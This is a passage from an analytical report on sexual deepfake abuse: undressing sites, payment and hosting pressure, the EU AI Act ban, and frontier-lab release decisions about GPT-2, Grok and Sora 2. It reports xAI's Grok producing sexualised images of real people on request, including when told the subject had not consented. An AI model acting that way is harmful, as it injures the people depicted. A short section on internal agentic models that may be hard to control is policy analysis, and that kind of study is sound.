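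These sites depend on ordinary companies. They accepted payment through services such as Visa, Stripe and PayPal, and 12 let customers sign in with a Google account. Many paid commissions, sometimes half of the revenue, to people who brought in new customers. Several sold access to their software so that others could open undressing sites under their own names. This makes closures less effective, because one supplier can support many sites and a reseller who loses a website can start another without building the software.

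Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude from earlier research that cutting off payments has had limited effects on harmful sites. Some sites turned to less scrupulous advertising networks and others to cryptocurrency. CivitAI also turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew. Several undressing sites already accepted it in 2024.

Still, paying in cryptocurrency is inconvenient for a briefly curious teenager with a bank card. Payment pressure could reduce the number of such customers even if every site survived, and counting only the surviving sites would not show this. The pressure has less effect on 4chan, where people fulfil many requests for free, and on the other two sites, where much of the material is free to view.

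Hosting companies can act more abruptly. MrDeepFakes closed after seven years because one supplier stopped serving it. A site can prepare for this by arranging several suppliers in different countries, as Website A appears to have done.

### Displacement and higher cost

Removing a site or model can drive abusers elsewhere and also make abuse harder. If they move to a site that is harder to use, some will give up and the rest will spend more time or money.

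There is moderate evidence that abuse moved elsewhere. The growth on Website A and 4chan and the press reports about CivitAI's models are consistent with this. Qiwei and colleagues write that abuse shifted to uncooperative platforms and encrypted apps after the UK made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. None of these sources compares the number of people who left one place with the number who arrived in another.

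There is hardly any direct evidence that removals made abuse more expensive. The best evidence is still forum members' complaints after Google's Colab ban. Prices have mostly fallen for other reasons. Gibson and colleagues found an average price of $0.64 on the undressing sites, while sellers on MrDeepFakes asked $87.50 for a video. The comparison exaggerates the fall because a still picture is worth less than a video, but a sexual deepfake clearly costs very little now.

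The closure of MrDeepFakes may have made better fakes harder to make, because beginners can no longer use the guides and quick answers on its forum. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people now succeed in making convincing videos.

The requests on 4chan could help to answer this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the increase as growing demand, but men who lost their usual supplier would also have to ask more often. If people fulfilled a smaller share of requests after May 2025, or took longer to do so, the closure would have made abuse harder even though the board became busier. If people fulfilled the additional requests as quickly as before, the closure probably achieved little. Researchers could check this without viewing the images by using an existing archive of the board's text.

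### Bans on undressing tools

Removing images on request helps only after someone has made and published them. To intervene earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on undressing tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, under which nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

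The ban affects more than websites that advertise undressing. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies may offer AI systems in the EU only if they have adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, such as abuse-detection software. GitHub's 2024 rule, by contrast, did not restrict general-purpose image models. The EU approach suits current tools better because a general model can undress people even if nobody designed it to.

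National authorities enforce the ban, and they will find it easiest to act against companies with offices and revenue in Europe. The owner of an anonymous offshore site may never pay a fine. Shultz and colleagues, who wrote before the ban applied, wanted the rules to extend to both the pages that direct visitors to undressing tools and the misuse of open-weights models. Even if authorities press a host to remove such a model, they can't easily find the people who already have it.

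In the United States, similar bans face constitutional objections. Minnesota passed a law against undressing technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues that the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of free speech, although he thinks people should shun such tools and those who use them. A narrower law might survive, but it would have to distinguish an undressing tool from an ordinary image editor.

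The EU ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Its fixed starting date makes it a good subject for another synthetic control study. Researchers could compare visits from EU countries to the leading undressing sites with visits from a weighted mixture of non-EU countries. They would also need to track the worldwide total, because Europeans who hide their location with a virtual private network would appear to be visiting from elsewhere.

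## Release decisions at frontier AI laboratories

The company that builds an AI model decides what the model will do and who may use it before any regulator gets involved. The developers of the most capable general models, often called frontier laboratories, have argued about such decisions since 2019, when OpenAI released a text generator gradually over nine months. Two later decisions, about xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's video app Sora 2, concerned the use of people's likenesses. By 2026 laboratories were also deciding who should have access to models that find flaws in software.

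### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI feared misuse, so it published the smallest version first and the largest last. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
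|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training. The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the largest model. That was reasonable for a single release, but a laboratory that compares each model only with the previous one can end up publishing a model it would never have released without the intermediate steps. The increase in credibility from May to November was more than four times the increase from August to November.

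OpenAI let four outside research groups study the full GPT-2 model before releasing it to the public. This partly answers the objection that withholding a model prevents independent testing. One group, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions it had released. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. The text may not have been good enough to be useful to criminals, or the misuse may have gone undetected. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. In August it had said that misuse of the third version might change its plans, but not how much misuse that would take.

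Detection was no easier for text than for faces and voices. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. In November it published a detector that caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, and acknowledged that publishing it would also help people evade detection.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so replication had taken at most six months. But nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had chosen to follow OpenAI's example and hold back their larger models. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case.

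MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the delay pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it "a useful experiment". Both views are defensible. The delay led to research on misuse and detection that might otherwise have come later, but nobody can show that it prevented misuse, because there is no known misuse to measure.

### Grok

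xAI released Grok first and restricted it later. The company also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late 2025 anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. A user could therefore make and post a sexual deepfake with one public message. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this had previously taken four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a picture, generating the image and posting it.

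Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, measured the surge that followed Musk's post of an undressed woman. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. (Qiwei and colleagues, who cite the same count, describe each period as a week.)

There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent,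 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million images. The Center's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in swimwear.

The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of children. It based this estimate on 101 such pictures in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the real number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

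Both estimates may include pictures of invented people or of the users themselves, so neither is an exact count of sexual deepfakes. But many requests evidently concerned somebody else. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the messages mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. The software carried out plainly worded requests, so users did not have to trick it.

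On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without paying. On 14 January X announced that it would stop the account from putting real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. DW also quotes a promise to block such images on X in countries where they are illegal.

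AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images before and after the first restriction. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters tested the chatbot itself. Fontana and colleagues studied the public account some weeks later.

| Measured by | Part of Grok | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Public account | 25 December to 1 January | About half of images showed people in minimal attire |
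| AI Forensics | Public account | 13 to 14 January | Under 10 percent did |
| Reuters | Chatbot | 14 to 16 January | 45 of 55 requests produced a sexualised image |
| Reuters | Chatbot | 27 to 28 January | 29 of 43 did |
| Fontana and colleagues | Public account | 19 February to 27 March | About 3 percent of conversations with a generated image produced a sexual deepfake |

The fall that AI Forensics found is large, and no other study compares the public account before and after the restrictions. But AI Forensics took its second sample around the time X announced the block on revealing clothing, so the payment rule, or some change X didn't announce, may have caused most of the fall. The payment rule also changed who was asking for images, as verified users' share rose from 22 percent to nearly all of them. The study had no comparison group, although it measured a percentage, which is less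 sensitive than a total to users losing interest.

Some of the abuse may have moved from X to the same company's Grok app or website. This was easier than finding another site, as users of MrDeepFakes had to do when it closed. AI Forensics reported that people were making far more explicit pictures and videos on the app and website than on X, and that the service still generated sexualised images of people on 20 January.

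The Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and often told xAI's chatbot that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. The chatbot complied with 82 percent of requests in the first round and 67 percent in the second, but there were so few attempts that the difference could be due to chance. Its competitors ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time, so refusal was technically possible in January 2026.

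The 3 percent that Fontana and colleagues found can't be compared with the figures from AI Forensics, because it covers only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery and Grok complied, a much narrower category than minimal attire. A language model flagged 2,643 candidates among about 50,000 conversations, and one person checked them all and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The study began after the restrictions, so Fontana and colleagues don't know whether this kind of abuse had risen or fallen.

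They found that nine users accounted for 20 percent of the confirmed cases. If X was applying its own rule, all nine were paying subscribers, so the company presumably had their billing details. Suspending them might have removed a fifth of the known abuse, at least until they opened new accounts.

X has the complete record and could have produced better figures than any of these, but it turned down a request for research data from Fontana and colleagues in late 2025. They instead collected public posts through their own accounts, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules.

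In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of well-known women, and xAI removed the ones it had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not concluded it by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had by then filed three annual risk reports on its service without assessing Grok in any of them, and cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

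### Sora 2

OpenAI built a consent check into the app it launched on 30 September 2025 for Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound. Users who wanted to appear in videos had to create a "cameo", later called a character, from their own face and voice. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that they could choose who was allowed to use their cameo and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that featured them, including other people's drafts. This gave people considerably more control than most voice cloning companies do, since those companies ask for consent once, if at all.

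OpenAI's Sora app was supposed to show real people only if they had opted in. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists a block on public figures and restrictions on uploading videos or realistic pictures of people. Downloaded videos carried a moving watermark, and each file contained a signed record of its origin.

OpenAI tested its filters with thousands of prompts designed to provoke violations. The filters stopped 98.4 percent of the sexual material that involved someone's likeness, and wrongly stopped 2.4 percent of the acceptable material in that category. The published results have no category for an inoffensive video of someone who did not agree to appear. A filter for nudity or violence would pass such a video, so the block on real people has to stop it.

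In the first weeks, that block failed to stop users from generating the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and talent agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston had a union and Hollywood's largest agencies to press his complaint, but a private person might never learn that such a video existed, because OpenAI told people about videos of themselves only if they had a cameo and the video used it.

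In another case, a video passed the consent check but was still unpleasant. The journalist Katie Notopoulos had allowed anyone to use her cameo, and a stranger made a video of her as a pregnant woman. His profile consisted entirely of such videos, which she recognised as fetish material. Willison, a programmer who quoted her account on his blog, doubted that any classifier could recognise every fetish. OpenAI responded to this kind of problem by letting users restrict how others portrayed them from 5 October. By March 2026, users could also turn on a stricter setting against embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

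OpenAI relaxed another rule that month. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, says that users could now make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had agreed. Consumer Reports found that this kind of declaration was no obstacle at four voice cloning companies. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to those made with cameos, which would limit the damage from a false declaration but not prevent one.

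The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. AP (2026) recalled the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the company wanted to simplify its product range. Sora closed on 26 April. Nobody appears to have published a count of the unauthorised likenesses it produced, so it is hard to say how much better its consent check worked than Grok's later restrictions. Sora was at least designed to require people's consent before using their faces.

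### Models for defenders first

A model that finds security flaws in software can help maintainers repair a program, but it can also help intruders break into it. Under a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic has given such a model first to organisations that can fix software. OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine was based on a similar idea, but it gave banks only a warning, not the tool itself.

Giving defenders early access to a model is useful only if they can act on what they learn before attackers have a similar one. A model may find software flaws much faster than people can fix them, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers who can't suddenly handle hundreds of reports.

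A laboratory could help maintainers by supplying tested fixes with its reports or by paying for their time. It could also base wider release on how many of the serious flaws maintainers have fixed, rather than on a date.

Researchers can't judge whether defenders benefited just by counting the flaws a model finds. They would also need to know how many of the reported flaws attackers later exploited, and whether a fix was available by then.

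### Keeping the strongest models internal

A laboratory can also keep a model entirely in-house. The case for this is strongest when the laboratory's own developers doubt that they can control the model or prevent its misuse.

Unlike the withheld voice models, a frontier model may still be dangerous when it is kept internal. VALL-E 2 could only produce speech when a researcher asked for it, so keeping it on Microsoft's computers removed nearly all the danger. A frontier model that works as an agent can write and run software inside the company. If it is hard to control, the company's own systems are at risk even when no customer has access.

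Internal use also leaves outsiders with less information. Users and independent researchers find faults in public models, as they did with Grok, but they learn about an internal model only through company disclosures or leaks to journalists. Meanwhile, the company could use the model for its own research and products, while its competitors and the public could not. These are stronger reasons for outside inspection of internal models than for releasing a model that its own developers can't control.

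### How far the comparison holds

The history of face and voice synthesis suggests that other developers will copy a withheld frontier model. Groups replicated GPT-2 within six months, and a student replicated Google's voice cloning method in a year. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public models from American laboratories.

Imitators can now also use distillation, a method the student lacked, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that offers its model online may therefore help competitors copy it even if the weights never leave its computers. Keeping the model internal would prevent this, since outsiders would have no outputs to train on.

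Safeguards also depend on who runs the model, as they do with voice cloning. X could restrict Grok's account within days because the model ran on the company's own machines. Microsoft could not restrict the copies of VibeVoice that people had already downloaded.

The comparison is weaker on cost, because a university could have afforded to train VALL-E, but only a few companies and governments can pay to train a frontier model. With so few developers, agreement among them should be easier to reach and more useful. The restraint that followed GPT-2 is modest evidence that laboratories will sometimes follow one another. But their restraint may achieve little when one company declines to join them. The refusals of three competing chatbots did not protect the women whose pictures were on X from Grok.

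Delay may also be worth more for some frontier models than it was for deepfakes. If a face-swapping program appears a year late, some people escape abuse during that year, but their faces are no harder to copy afterwards. Software flaws repaired during a delay, by contrast, stay repaired. Some misuse of frontier models could also do enormous damage in a single incident, for example by disabling hospitals or helping someone make a biological weapon, so a few months could matter a great deal if people use them to prepare.

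Supporters of openness doubt that companies can be trusted to judge these dangers alone. They can point out that journalists, non-profits and academics produced the main statistics on abuse involving Grok while X refused to share data. Open weights also let researchers examine a model without the owner's permission and let people adapt it for purposes the owner neglects. Within months of the first GPT-2 release, programmers had used the smaller versions to build tools such as a code autocompleter.

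Those who favour restriction answer that a laboratory can give outsiders access without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with its four research partners. They add that a laboratory can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. One objection is that the company can then choose who examines its model and exclude likely critics. A regulator with the power to require access would address much of this objection, and a laboratory can keep the weights private while giving researchers data on how people misuse its service.

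Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether an abuser needs the best model available. Older free software is good enough to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, so restricting the newest image model does little to protect her. An attacker looking for a flaw that every earlier tool has missed may need the newest model, and even a few months' delay in getting it gives defenders a chance to find the flaw first.
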